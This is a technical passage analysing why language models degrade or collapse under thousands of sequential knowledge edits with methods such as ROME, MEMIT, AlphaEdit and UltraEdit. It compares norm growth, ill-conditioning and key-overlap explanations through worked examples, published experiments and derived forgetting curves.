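Edit A assigns the value (0, 2) to the key (0.6, 0.8). Before the edit, the matrix returns (0.6, 0.8) for this key, so the residual δ is (−0.6, 1.2). Because the key has length 1, the update is δkᵀ, and the edited matrix has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (0.72, 1.96). The overlap coefficient between the edited key and the stored one is 0.6, so the stored fact's value moves by 0.6δ, or (−0.36, 0.72).

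The table compares this edit with four other changes, each made to the original matrix:

| Change | Squared norm | κ | Value for the stored key | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| A: (0.6, 0.8) now returns (0, 2) | 5 | 2.76 | (0.64, 0.72) | 0.80 |
| B: (0, 1) now returns (0, 2) | 5 | 2 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| C: (0.6, 0.8) now returns (−0.8, 0.6) | 2 | infinite | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.85 |
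| D: every entry of W doubles | 8 | 1 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| E: (0.6, 0.8) now returns (−0.6, −0.8) | 2 | 1 | (0.28, −0.96) | 1.20 |

Edits A and B each replace a value of length 1 with one of length 2, so they raise the norm equally. But A distorts the stored fact, while B leaves it unchanged because B's key is perpendicular to that fact's key.

Edits C and E both replace a value of length 1 with another of length 1, so the norm stays the same. After C, the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) both return (−0.8, 0.6), so the matrix's smallest singular value is zero and κ is infinite. Edit E turns W into a reflection, which leaves κ at 1, yet it moves the stored fact further than C does. Neither the norm nor κ measures how much an edit has disturbed a particular fact.

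Doubling the matrix (D) lengthens every value without changing its direction. Whether this is harmful depends on the rest of the model, since the other layers' outputs have not doubled.

### How a larger matrix increases interference

The interference a model receives from an edit is the overlap times the residual, so a longer residual does as much harm as a proportionally larger overlap. Hu and colleagues argue that overlap must be the root of the problem because an edit with zero residual would change nothing. They are right that an actual edit causes no interference only when the overlap is zero, but a model can tolerate some interference, so the length of the residual also matters.

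Suppose the search for a target always doubles the value the matrix returns, a crude version of the feedback that Mingda Liu and colleagues measured. On the original matrix, an edit to the key (0.6, 0.8) then has a residual of length 1 and moves the stored value by 0.6. If edit B comes first, the matrix returns (0.6, 1.6) for that key, so the residual has length 1.71 and the stored value moves by 1.03. Edit B left the stored fact and the overlap of 0.6 unchanged, but it made the next edit 71% more damaging.

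If the whole matrix were doubled, the same edit would move the stored value by 1.2, but that value would have length 2, so the relative change would still be 60%. Growth worsens relative interference when it lengthens the values being edited more than the values already stored.

In real models, the lengths of the keys seem to change little during editing. Mingda Liu and colleagues repeated their measurements in whitened coordinates, which determine the overlap coefficient. The keys still hardly varied in length, while the values still grew with the weights. Any increase in the overlap coefficients would therefore have to come from the angles between keys, which these measurements do not cover.

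An experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that interference can fall while the overlaps stay the same. They made 200 ROME edits to Llama 2 and, for the first 100 facts, compared the value each key returned immediately after its own edit with the value it returned after all 200. ROME changes only one matrix, so the keys and their overlaps did not change. In a two-dimensional projection, the two sets of values lay far apart, but they lay close together once PRUNE had shrunk the accumulated update. This measurement is rough, because a projection can hide differences, but it suggests that PRUNE, which was designed to control κ, reduces interference as well as the norm.

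### How interference changes later edits

Interference also affects the edits that follow it. For a new key k with target v, the residual is

v − W_(n−1)k = (v − W_0k) − Σ p(k_i, k) δ_i

where the sum runs over the earlier edits. The first part is the change the fact would have needed in the original model. The sum is the interference that earlier edits have already caused at this key, which the new edit has to correct.

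With fixed targets, these corrections shrink toward zero, each 0.6 times as long as the one before. After edit A, restoring the stored fact takes a residual of length 0.80. This repair moves A's inserted value by 0.48, and repairing that value moves the stored one by 0.29. But if every new search produces a longer target value, the corrections need not shrink, and interference and residuals can increase each other.

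The batch-equivalent update subtracts this sum explicitly. Bingqing Liu and colleagues describe a more general version with two parameters. The first controls how strongly the update protects earlier keys, and the second controls how much of the sum it subtracts. Setting both to 1 gives the batch-equivalent editor. Setting only the second to 0 gives an editor that protects earlier keys but does not subtract their effect on the new value.

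### How overlap increases the norm and κ

Overlap between keys can also make the matrix grow faster. If C is the identity and every key has length 1, the squared norm of the total change after n edits is

Σ‖δ_i‖² + Σ (δ_iᵀδ_j)(k_iᵀk_j)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different edits. Suppose that every residual has length 1. If the keys are perpendicular, the second sum is zero, and the total change has a norm of 100 after 10,000 edits. If the products in the second sum average just 0.001, the norm is 332. If all the edits were identical, it would be 10,000.

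The same alignment affects κ. When the keys are perpendicular to one another and so are the residuals, the total change has many singular values of 1. When the edits are identical, it has only one nonzero singular value, which equals the number of edits. A rising κ may therefore mean that many edits change the weights in the same direction.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the smallest singular value hardly changed, so κ rose almost in proportion to the largest one. The norm can respond much later because it combines thousands of singular values. For a matrix with a norm of 100 and a largest singular value of 10, raising that value to 30 triples κ but increases the norm by only 4%. Raising it to 935, the size that MEMIT's accumulated update reached after 200 edits, multiplies κ by about 94 and the norm by 9.4. κ could therefore be an earlier warning sign than the norm, even if both reflect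 the same growth.

*BetaEdit* uses the link between overlap and norm to explain why protecting the keys of earlier edits not only helps retain those edits but also preserves MMLU scores, which are unrelated to them. It proposes that protection reduces the overlap between each update and earlier ones, which shrinks the second sum above and keeps the total change small. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, the difference in norm between protected and unprotected MEMIT widened as edits accumulated and became more likely to overlap.

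This is plausible, but protection also weakens the edits. Take MEMIT's formula with C_0 equal to the identity, an earlier edit to the key (0, 1), and a new edit to (0.6, 0.8):

| Share of δ | Without protection | With (0, 1) protected |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted for the new key | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Reaching the earlier edit, (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Reaching the stored fact, (1, 0) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Norm of the update, relative to δ | 0.50 | 0.43 |

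The protected update is smaller only because it inserts less of the new fact. If both had to insert all of δ, the protected update would be about 6% larger. Protection also shifts some of the interference from the earlier edit to the stored fact. A real matrix has far more directions, so these side effects should be smaller until edits fill much of the space. Still, reducing overlap with one set of facts doesn't automatically reduce the norm or the interference with other facts.

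### Stages of one process

The three explanations may describe different stages of the same process, since overlap is a property of the keys, while the norm and κ are properties of the weights. Edits with similar keys and residuals add up in a few directions, which raises both the norm of the weight matrix and κ. The matrix then returns longer values, and the search for new targets produces longer residuals. As a result, the same overlaps cause larger changes to other facts, and later edits start from values that earlier edits have distorted. With MEMIT, the process can also change the keys that reach later layers.

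Any explanation has to include interference in the broad sense, because the edited matrix affects the rest of the model only through its outputs. If those outputs stayed the same for all ordinary inputs, the model would behave as before, whatever had happened to the norm or κ. The disagreement is over whether the outputs change so much because of overlap between keys, long residuals, or damage to especially sensitive directions.

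### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation can be tested by holding its factor fixed while the others vary. Taken alone, they make these predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen if its factor is held fixed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm growth | The model keeps its general ability, even if κ rises and keys overlap | The model collapses while the norm stays near its original value |
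| Ill-conditioning | The model keeps its general ability, even if the norm grows | The model collapses while κ stays the same |
| Damaged singular directions | The model survives if the leading directions are intact, even if the rest of the matrix grows | Changes of equal size do equal damage in any direction |
| Overlap between keys | With overlaps close to zero, other facts survive even long residuals | Forgetting speeds up or the model collapses although the overlaps remain small |

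Each explanation can also be tested by increasing one factor while holding the others fixed. If that factor is a cause, the damage should appear sooner. If key overlap is the cause, the model should also first lose the facts whose keys overlap most with those of the edited facts.

A fair test must keep the edits equally strong, because a method that barely inserts new facts will do little damage. In *BetaEdit*, doubling MEMIT's preservation weight to 30,000 reduced the total change somewhat but noticeably worsened editing performance. Norm-anchor scaling preserves editing performance better. Mingda Liu and colleagues took the quarter of facts whose target values the scaling shortened most and edited each one in a fresh copy of Llama 3. MEMIT's combined score fell only from 93.0 to 91.8, and AlphaEdit's rose slightly, from 91.0 to 91.3.

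Researchers also need to measure the factors they are not trying to control. MOSE keeps the norm and κ constant, but it seems to reduce interference too. For 2,000 edits, Xu and colleagues compared the model's final-layer representations of the edited facts after applying each update alone and after applying all the updates together. The two sets were clearly separate with RECT but nearly coincided with MOSE. Edit E shows that a constant norm and κ cannot guarantee this match on their own.

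If the factors are stages of one process, it should matter at which stage a method intervenes. Stopping target values from growing should slow the rise of the norm, κ and interference together. Trimming large singular values afterwards should only delay the damage, because later searches can still produce longer residuals. Bingqing Liu and colleagues' second parameter allows a more gradual test. With the same keys and facts, subtracting more of the accumulated interference should postpone the collapse further.

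## What experiments that hold one factor fixed show

Several published experiments change one part of the editing procedure and keep the model and the facts the same. None completely isolates the norm, the condition number or the overlap between keys, but some rule out a simple version of one explanation, and others show that an editor works for a different reason from the one its designers gave.

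### The same facts in one update or in thousands

Bingqing Liu and colleagues compared batch and sequential editing on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Batch editing still worked with 10,000 CounterFact facts, about five times as many as MEMIT and AlphaEdit could handle when editing one fact at a time. The same gap appeared in edit success and in how well the model could still classify the sentiment of a text.

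Batch editing did not cause the collapse, even though it used the same subjects, whose keys overlap about as much either way. Superposition by itself is therefore not enough to cause collapse, at least up to 10,000 facts. Llama 3's keys have 14,336 coordinates, so the test always had fewer new facts than dimensions, although the new facts had to share the space with everything already stored in the model.

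Crowding more facts into one batch still reduced accuracy. On Qwen3 8B, the share of edits for which the new answer became the top prediction fell from 97.6% with 2,000 CounterFact facts to 91.3% with 10,000. The share of neighborhood prompts that the model still answered correctly fell from 10.8% to 8.8%. These losses are small and steady, with no sign of sudden failure.

The comparison doesn't rule out interference, though, because a joint solution can remove interference while the keys still overlap. Suppose C is the identity and two facts have the keys k_1 = (1, 0) and k_2 = (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. Their original values need to change by δ_1 and δ_2. An editor that inserts the facts one after the other uses a residual of δ_2 − 0.6δ_1 for the second, which also changes the first fact's value by 0.6 of that residual. The first fact's value ends up changing by 0.64δ_1 + 0.6δ_2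 instead of δ_1. The matrix with columns δ_1 and (δ_2 − 0.6δ_1)/0.8 is a joint solution that makes both changes exactly.

The joint solution also has a larger norm than the sequential one. If δ_1 and δ_2 are perpendicular and have length 1, the joint norm is 1.77 and the sequential norm is 1.28. In long runs, however, the sequential matrix grows far more, so something else must be making its updates longer.

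### Why fixed targets cannot run away

The likeliest candidate is drift in the target values. ROME's formula implies a limit on how far a matrix can move if the targets stay fixed, though Bingqing Liu and colleagues do not make this argument. Suppose again that C is the identity, and that some matrix W* returns the right target value for every key. After edit n, the current matrix agrees with W* on the key k_n, so (W* − W_n)k_n = 0. It follows that

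⟨W* − W_n, δ_nk_nᵀ⟩ = δ_nᵀ(W* − W_n)k_n = 0

The step just taken is perpendicular to the remaining distance, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖W_(n−1) − W*‖² = ‖W_n − W*‖² + ‖δ_n‖² / ‖k_n‖²

So an edit cannot move the matrix further from W*. An edit may undo earlier ones, but after any number of steps the matrix is at most twice as far from W_0 as W* is. When C is estimated from text, the same holds for WC^(1/2), which determines the average disturbance to ordinary outputs. MEMIT, applied to one fact and one layer at a time, takes a shorter step in the same direction, so the limit applies to it too.

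Overlap affects the limit through the size of W*. In the example, raising the overlap from 0.6 to 0.99 raises the norm of the joint solution from 1.77 to about 10. Strongly overlapping keys can therefore allow a large total change, but the change does not keep growing when the same facts are edited again.

Real sequential editing breaks the assumption because the search for each target starts from the latest model, and changes in lower layers alter the keys that enter higher ones. The resulting changes in the targets or the keys can move W*.

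Drift alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause degradation either. With Bingqing Liu and colleagues' batch-equivalent update, 93.8% of 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3 8B succeeded, compared with 92.1% for ordinary batch editing, even though the targets came from the latest model and the keys in higher layers shifted. This update corrects for what earlier edits have contributed, which plain sequential MEMIT does not do.

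Collapse may therefore need both targets that move with the weights and updates that ignore part of what earlier edits have changed. The evidence is incomplete, since the evidence about targets covers a single layer and the evidence about updates comes from edit scores on a different model. A further experiment on Llama 3 also supports this explanation. When Bingqing Liu and colleagues raised the strength of protection for earlier keys from 0 to 0.5, the edits lasted longer even without subtracting any accumulated interference.

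### Target lengths fixed over 20,877 edits

Norm-anchor scaling comes closer to changing a single quantity, because it only resets the length of each target value. Mingda Liu and colleagues tested it on every CounterFact fact in their version of the dataset, 20,877 in all, with one fact per update. The zsRE column comes from a separate run of 19,086 edits:

| Llama 3 8B | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | zsRE efficacy |
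|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 | 36.1 |
| PRUNE | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 22.3 |
| AlphaEdit with rescaled values | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 | 93.2 |

The last two rows are the only pair that differs in just one respect. PRUNE also lacks AlphaEdit's protection for earlier edits, so the 48-point gap between PRUNE and the rescaled editor does not measure what norm control achieves.

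General ability followed the same pattern. Mingda Liu and colleagues tracked five GLUE tasks and MMLU throughout the CounterFact run. Without rescaling, the scores of models edited with MEMIT, PRUNE, RECT and AlphaEdit fell almost to zero, typically within the first 4,000 edits. With rescaling, the model edited with AlphaEdit kept most of its scores to the end. Its paraphrase recognition declined noticeably but stayed well above zero.

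PRUNE's result is a problem for the conditioning account. PRUNE trims the large singular values that raise κ, so if those values caused collapse, models edited with PRUNE should withstand more edits than models edited with plain MEMIT. With either method, Llama 3 collapsed at the 400-edit checkpoint and GPT-J at the 1,600-edit checkpoint. However, the researchers used a version of PRUNE from AlphaEdit's published code, and PRUNE's developers had found clear benefits over a few hundred edits.

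On GPT-J, rescaling doubled the number of edits MEMIT and PRUNE could make before collapsing, to 3,200, and raised RECT's from 2,800 to 4,800. AlphaEdit collapsed at 17,000 edits without rescaling and did not collapse with it. On Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit degraded much less. Its efficacy without rescaling was still 84.6 after the full CounterFact run, and rescaling raised this to 90.4 but lowered the paraphrase score from 58.4 to 55.1. The importance of target lengths seems to vary greatly between models.

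Even on Llama 3, a lot of damage to neighboring facts remained after the lengths were fixed. When Mingda Liu and colleagues made single edits to separate copies of the model, AlphaEdit with rescaling had a neighborhood score of 86.6. The score was 64.6 after 10,000 edits to one copy and 60.4 after 20,877. The test facts differ somewhat between these runs, but that probably doesn't explain a loss of more than 20 points. The loss looks like ordinary interference, which accumulates even when no target value gets longer.

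Rescaling does not isolate the norm of W, because it also limits the residuals. With a target of length τ,

‖δ‖ ≤ τ + ‖v_old‖

Without rescaling, the target can lengthen along with v_old. Shorter residuals also cause less interference, so the success of rescaling supports the norm explanation and the interference explanation about equally well. It does show that an editor can last at least five times longer without any change in the overlaps between keys.

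Another comparison keeps target length fixed and varies the number of updates. Mingda Liu and colleagues made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT2-XL with rescaled AlphaEdit, either singly or in batches of 500. Efficacy was 72.4 with single edits and 97.1 with batches. Both runs had the same number of facts and the same target length, so solving for many facts jointly must help in some other way, presumably by removing interference within each batch. On Llama 3 the scores were 92.8 and 93.7, so this benefit also depends on the model.

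### AlphaEdit without its projection

AlphaEdit was supposed to work because its projection P keeps edits out of the directions that stored facts use. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, tested this by switching the projection off. With P replaced by the identity, the formula becomes

Δ = RK_1ᵀ(K_pK_pᵀ + K_1K_1ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The coefficient λ sets the penalty on the size of the update. This formula has no term for the facts that the model knew before editing.

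They made 975 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct in batches of 100. Over most of the range of λ they tried, the efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores were nearly the same with and without the projection, because the default projection removes very little. Only a few dozen of the key directions have eigenvalues above AlphaEdit's cutoff, so the projection matrix P is close to the identity matrix.

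Stored facts use those few dozen directions most, so one might still expect removing them to matter. But the term K_pK_pᵀ may already protect these directions, because it protects the keys of newly edited facts, which probably use the same ones.

When Yang and colleagues lowered the cutoff so that the projection removed more directions, the neighborhood score rose but the efficacy and paraphrase scores fell sharply. Storing new facts apparently requires some of the directions that old facts occupy, as the superposition account predicts.

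The penalty λ, by contrast, was essential. At λ = 0.00001 the edit scores collapsed, and the size of the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during the run. At 0.0001 there were large temporary spikes, and from 0.001 upwards the updates stayed bounded. The exact value made little difference between 0.001 and 1, where the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama 3, 1.6 on Qwen2.5 and 0.4 on Olmo 3.

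The reasoning behind Bingqing Liu and colleagues' linear bound explains part of this. For a single fact, the formula implies

‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ / (2√λ)

An update comes closest to this ceiling when most of the new key lies in directions that earlier edits have already covered, so that only a small part of the key can be used to make the change. Overlap with earlier keys therefore makes an edit large, up to a limit set by λ. The ceiling is half of ‖δ‖ when λ = 1 and about 158 times ‖δ‖ when λ = 0.00001.

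For a given λ, the ceiling rises only if the residuals get longer. Overlap alone can hardly produce growth of many orders of magnitude within one run, so the residuals very probably grew too. This fits the feedback loop that Mingda Liu and colleagues describe, although Yang and colleagues measured the updates, not the residuals.

The ablation separates the projection from the penalty, but both versions of the editor protected the keys of earlier edits, so it doesn't show how much of AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT comes from that protection. In the same experiments, MEMIT, which protects stored facts but not earlier edits, scored 48.0 for efficacy, compared with 99.8 for AlphaEdit. The penalty, like ENCORE's, also improves the conditioning of the matrix being inverted, though not necessarily that of W.

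The run also had only ten updates. A penalty on disturbing stored facts could matter more later, and in the *BetaEdit* experiments removing it contributed to a collapse on Llama 3 by 5,000 edits. A short run can also make a method look safe when it isn't. AlphaEdit's edit scores on Qwen2.5 were high in Yang and colleagues' test, but Anand found that after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits the same model's MMLU score was close to chance.

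Yang and colleagues then built an editor, FisherEdit, that penalizes changes to some weights more than others. They base each weight's penalty on the squared gradient of the model's loss, averaged over 1,000 MMLU questions. This average estimates the Fisher information, which measures how strongly predictions depend on that weight. Using a uniform penalty instead left efficacy at 99.9 but lowered the neighborhood score from 75.7 to 72.2. Reducing the penalty on only the most sensitive 1% of weights lowered the neighborhood score from 75.7 to 74.0.

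This looks like evidence that where a change is made matters as well as how large it is, but the effect may be fragile. Across three runs with the edits in shuffled order, FisherEdit's neighborhood score averaged 73.9, almost the same as AlphaEdit's 73.8. Changing the order of the edits therefore moved the score by about as much as removing the protection for sensitive weights.

### Random noise of the same size

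If only the norm of the change mattered, random noise of the same norm should do as much harm as editing. Anand tested this on Qwen2.5 7B by adding random low-rank matrices to the layers that an editor changes. He scaled the noise in each layer to the norm of the editor's update. The noise matched the edits in location, low rank and size, but not in direction.

The test used unedited facts. For each one, Anand showed the model a passage with a competing answer and measured how much more probable that answer was under the model than the one it remembered. This margin is useful if it is large when the model's choice is right and small when the choice is doubtful. To check this, he ranked the choices by margin size and calculated the error rate for those with the largest margins, then for progressively larger groups. The last column below gives the rise in the average of these error rates. The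 spread is the standard deviation of the margins relative to the unedited model, measured on passages with a false answer.

| Qwen2.5 7B, 1,000 edits or noise | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.628 | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Noise with matched norm | 0.625 | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 0.628 | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.605 | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |

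The matched noise had almost no effect, while both editors made the model much worse at determining when to rely on a passage. Anand then increased the noise in five steps. At the highest level, MMLU fell to 0.373 and perplexity rose to 26.0, but the error rose by only 0.088, less than with MEMIT. So the harm isn't a by-product of a general loss of ability, and changes of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. Zhang and colleagues found the same for general ability using equal-norm perturbations.

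Overlap between keys is a natural explanation. A random matrix of norm ε changes the value for a key k by an average squared length of ε²‖k‖²/d, where d is the number of coordinates in the key. A rank-one update of the same norm, acting along a direction that has a cosine of 0.1 with k, changes the value by a squared length of 0.01ε²‖k‖². With 10,000 coordinates, the change from the update is ten times as long as the change from the random matrix. Anand's test facts shared no subjects with the edited facts, but both sets of keys come from subject names and could easily overlap this much.

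However, the edits also differed from the random noise matrices by pushing the model towards particular answers. Anand tried to separate the effect of the edits' content from that of the procedure by training each edit towards another fact's answer. After 100 edits with an aggressively tuned LoRA, the shuffled answers shrank the spread to 0.45, about the same as the real ones (0.49), so the content of the edits hardly mattered there. At 1,000 edits, shuffling the answers destroyed models edited with a MEMIT-style formula, so the comparison was no longer useful.

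In a last experiment, Anand added different subsets of MEMIT's saved updates for five layers to the unedited model. All five together reduced the spread to 0.62, but any one alone left it between 0.97 and 1.03. Leaving out one of the five gave a spread between 0.79 and 0.85. The individual effects add up to a reduction of about 0.03, less than a tenth of the 0.38 reduction from all five together.

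This result is hard to explain by examining one matrix at a time. A layer's norm and condition number are the same whether or not the other layers are updated, and so are its key overlaps, at least for keys from the unedited model. Yet the harm depends almost entirely on the combination of updates. Changes in lower layers may alter the keys for higher ones, or the later parts of the model may tolerate a small disturbance but fail to correct a larger one.

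The study provides less evidence about collapse. MEMIT had not collapsed on this model, so the results show harm that occurs before collapse. AlphaEdit had collapsed, and Anand does not treat its larger rise in error (0.164) as a comparable result.

### Gradients kept on a fixed scale

UltraEdit and RLEdit standardize each gradient before they build an update from it, a step called lifelong normalization. With g as the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of W, and m and s as the running mean and standard deviation, each coordinate becomes

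ĝ = (g − m) / s

Both statistics cover all the edits so far. After a batch of n_t edits with average gradient ḡ, the mean m moves by (n_t/N_t)(ḡ − m), where N_t is the total number of edits up to that point.

Xin Ma and colleagues removed the normalization step from three editors on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They made 20,000 edits in 200 batches with UltraEdit and RLEdit, and 2,000 in 20 batches with MALMEN. All three editors collapsed without the normalization.

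The editors turn the normalized gradient into an update by ridge regression, which fits the desired changes while penalizing large weights. For one fact with key k, the update is, up to sign and a constant, ĝkᵀ/(‖k‖² + λ). Its norm is at most ‖ĝ‖/(2√λ), by the same reasoning as for AlphaEdit's penalty. Normalization keeps the typical length of ĝ fixed, so later updates need not grow when the weights and raw gradients do.

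Normalization also changes how updates combine. The inner product of two such updates is proportional to

(ĝ_iᵀĝ_j)(k_iᵀk_j)

If all the raw gradients share a common component, the first factor is usually positive and the updates reinforce one another. Subtracting the mean removes that component. The sum of 200 updates of norm 1 has a norm of about 142 if their average pairwise cosine is 0.5, but only about 14 if they are all perpendicular to one another.

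Ma and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the updates have bounded norms, which limits norm growth, and become closer to perpendicular as edits accumulate, which reduces interference between edits. Removing normalization takes away both properties, so we can't tell from the resulting collapse which one had prevented it. The running statistics also standardize the keys, which may directly reduce their overlap.

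More surprisingly, they also found that the second half of an edit sequence works better after the first half than on a fresh model. If the effects of edits simply accumulated, 10,000 earlier edits should leave a larger matrix and more interference, and make each new fact harder to add.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the running statistics. If r earlier batches contain n edits each, the editor starts the second half with the equivalent of rn extra samples, so its estimates of the mean and spread are more accurate. This is plausible, but the early edits also change the weights. Carrying over the statistics while restoring the original weights would separate the two effects.

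The proof also assumes that changes in the true mean and covariance of the gradients shrink faster than 1/t at step t. Gradients depend on the weights, so this comes close to assuming that the edited model is already stable. As a check, Ma and colleagues showed that the running estimates soon stop moving much. But with equal batches, a running mean gives each new batch a weight of 1/t, so it moves less over time even if the gradients keep fluctuating.

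Their method, StableEdit, follows from this account. It begins with a warm-up of similar edits so that the statistics are reliable before the real sequence starts. It also replaces the coordinate-by-coordinate scaling with full whitening, which multiplies the centred gradient by the inverse square root of the estimated covariance matrix. Whitening removes the correlations between coordinates that ordinary scaling leaves in place, so the updates should be closer to perpendicular.

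Other experiments show that normalization is not always enough. When Bingqing Liu and colleagues used RLEdit on Llama 3 with one fact per update, 88.0% of CounterFact edits succeeded after 300 edits and none after 6,000. In Mingda Liu and colleagues' run of 20,877 single edits, RLEdit had an efficacy of 65.4 and UltraEdit 60.1, though both stayed above 77 on zsRE. Ma and colleagues used batches of 100, which give a steadier estimate at each step and require far fewer updates. The results for RLEdit on zsRE also conflict, since Bingqing Liu and colleagues found that it failed completely there too by 6,000 edits, so differences in implementation probably matter as well.

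### Remedies that change several factors together

Researchers usually control an input to the update, such as the length of a target, the strength of a penalty or the scale of a gradient, and that input affects the norm, κ and interference together. ENCORE tested early stopping and the norm penalty separately, but both make updates smaller. In nearly all of these experiments, an editor that lasts longer therefore tends to support all three explanations to some degree.

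Using finished updates instead of new editing runs would avoid some of this. Researchers could take the total update from a collapsed model, as Anand did with MEMIT's layers, and scale it down until its norm matches that of a healthy edited model's update. Scaling changes the update's size but not its directions or the ratios between its singular values. If general ability returned at the matched norm, size would be the main cause; if it didn't, the directions would have to be the cause. Scaling the healthy model's update up to the collapsed model's norm would test the same question. Neither test requires searching for new targets, which could restart the feedback.

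## Which account predicts the shift from gradual to sudden forgetting

Disabling edits explain many of ROME's sudden losses, but models edited with MEMIT collapse without them. Any of the three explanations could account for a MEMIT-edited model getting worse, but it is harder to explain why the model declines slowly for hundreds of edits and then fails within a few more. Each explanation implies a differently shaped curve of ability against the number of edits. The curves below are the author's own derivations unless a source is named.

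### Interference and the lead of the right answer

A small disturbance to a fact usually does no harm, because the right answer starts with a lead, M, over each alternative. Suppose interference from n edits changes this lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of c√n. The right answer then scores higher than a given alternative with probability Φ(M/(c√n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If interference is instead a steady drift that shrinks every lead by the same amount with each edit, the model forgets a fact when the right answer's lead reaches zero.

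The table gives the percentage of facts that survive. N is the number of edits at which the typical disturbance equals the average lead. Leads that "vary widely" follow an exponential distribution, and "similar" leads follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is a quarter of the mean.

| Edits | Random, equal leads | Drift, leads vary widely | Drift, similar leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| N/4 | 98 | 78 | 99.9 |
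| N/2 | 92 | 61 | 98 |
| N | 84 | 37 | 50 |
| 2N | 76 | 14 | 0 |
| 4N | 69 | 2 | 0 |

Random interference produces a long, slow decline in accuracy. The decline is steeper if the right answer competes with 100,000 wrong answers that all start equally far behind, but the number of edits must still grow about 3.5-fold for accuracy to drop from 90% to 10%. Drift produces a sudden loss only if, for most facts, the right answer starts with a similar lead over the wrong ones, so that those facts fail at about the same time.

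Palit and colleagues built a small associative memory, with two weight matrices and a normalization step between them, that can forget either gradually or suddenly. It first learns two sets of facts, A and B, whose answers come from different halves of the vocabulary. When it then learns new facts whose answers all come from B's half, its recall of A collapses early in training. When the new answers come from the whole vocabulary, or when the keys are less similar, recall of A only fades gradually.

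Normalization makes the collapse sharper. If the shared drift has length s and the part of the hidden state specific to one fact is perpendicular to it with length σ, normalization multiplies the specific part by a factor proportional to 1/√(s² + σ²). At s = 3σ, the specific part has 32% of the strength it would have without drift.

Interference can therefore cause a rapid collapse, but only if the keys share a direction and the new answers push the model the same way. Typical editing experiments probably meet these conditions only weakly, because CounterFact's new answers include cities, languages and occupations, and multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the effect of directions that ordinary keys share. The small model also recovered much of A as training on the new facts continued, whereas edited models seldom recover.

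### A looser bound has no onset

The conditioning argument gives an upper limit on damage but doesn't predict how damage grows. Its main term is ‖E₁₁‖/s, where E₁₁ is the part of the update that matters and s is the smallest singular value of the corresponding block of the edited matrix. In the worst case, s falls from σ_min to σ_min − ‖E₁₁‖. The term is then 0.11 when ‖E₁₁‖ is a tenth of σ_min, 1 when it is half, and 9 when it is nine tenths, and it goes to infinity as ‖E₁₁‖ approaches σ_min.

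This would look like a sudden break only if s approached zero, and the smallest singular value of the whole matrix hardly moved in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Tracking the leading singular directions doesn't predict the onset either, because the sharp change Zhang and colleagues measured came after general ability had already fallen.

Ren and colleagues' analysis of fragile directions in the hidden states does predict a curve. If every edit pushes the same way along a weak direction, the relative change R_k grows in proportion to the number of edits. They acknowledge that this law assumes fixed directions, whereas the weak ones drift quickly during sequential editing. They expect the real damage to be worse than the law predicts but do not derive a faster rate.

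Models pass R_k = 1, where the change equals the normal signal, far too early for it to be the threshold. After a single edit to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, R_k exceeded 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions in layer 5, whether the edit used ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Yet the model's average score on five mathematics tests fell only from 53.5 to 53.1 after 100 AlphaEdit edits. With ROME, it fell to 50.7 after 10 edits and to zero after 100.

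Ren and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.96 between the typical R_k and MEMIT's edit success. A rank correlation uses only the order of the measurements, so it would be equally strong for a gradual decline and a sudden one.

### The edited layers' share of the final sum

The norm explanation comes closest to predicting a shift to sudden forgetting. Gupta and colleagues write that as the matrices grow, the final representation "suddenly" consists largely of the edited layers' outputs. However, they give the layers' shares only for the unedited model and after 10,000 edits, so these figures do not show how quickly the change occurred.

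A simple model, again the author's own, can fill the gap. Suppose that the edited layers supply 5% of the total length of the vectors in the final sum, as five layers at 1% each would. If their outputs become g times longer and everything else stays the same, their share is

0.05g / (0.05g + 0.95) = g / (g + 19)

This is about 10% at g = 2, 34% at g = 10 and 72% at g = 50. To reach the 85% that Gupta and colleagues measured for MEMIT, g would have to be about 108.

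How the share changes with the number of edits depends on how g grows. If g = e^(rn), the share is 1/(1 + 19e^(−rn)), an S-shaped curve that is steepest when the share is 50%. If g grows linearly, the share rises fastest at the first edit and more slowly with each later one.

The S-shaped curve is still fairly gentle. If the share reaches 50% at 1,000 edits, it rises from 10% to 90% over about 1,500 edits. The model's answers can change much more sharply, because an answer stays right until the edited layers' contribution outweighs its lead over the alternatives. Each question therefore has its own tipping point, a value of g at which the answer changes. Suppose the typical tipping point is g = 19, and about two thirds of them lie between 12 and 31 (a normal distribution for the logarithm of g, with a standard deviation of 0.5). The table compares exponential and linear growth, both of which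 reach g = 19 at 1,000 edits.

| Edits | Share, exponential | Share, linear | Answers still right, exponential | Answers still right, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| 500 | 19% | 34% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 750 | 32% | 43% | 93% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,250 | 68% | 55% | 7% | 34% |
| 1,500 | 81% | 60% | 0.2% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 66% | 0% | 9% |

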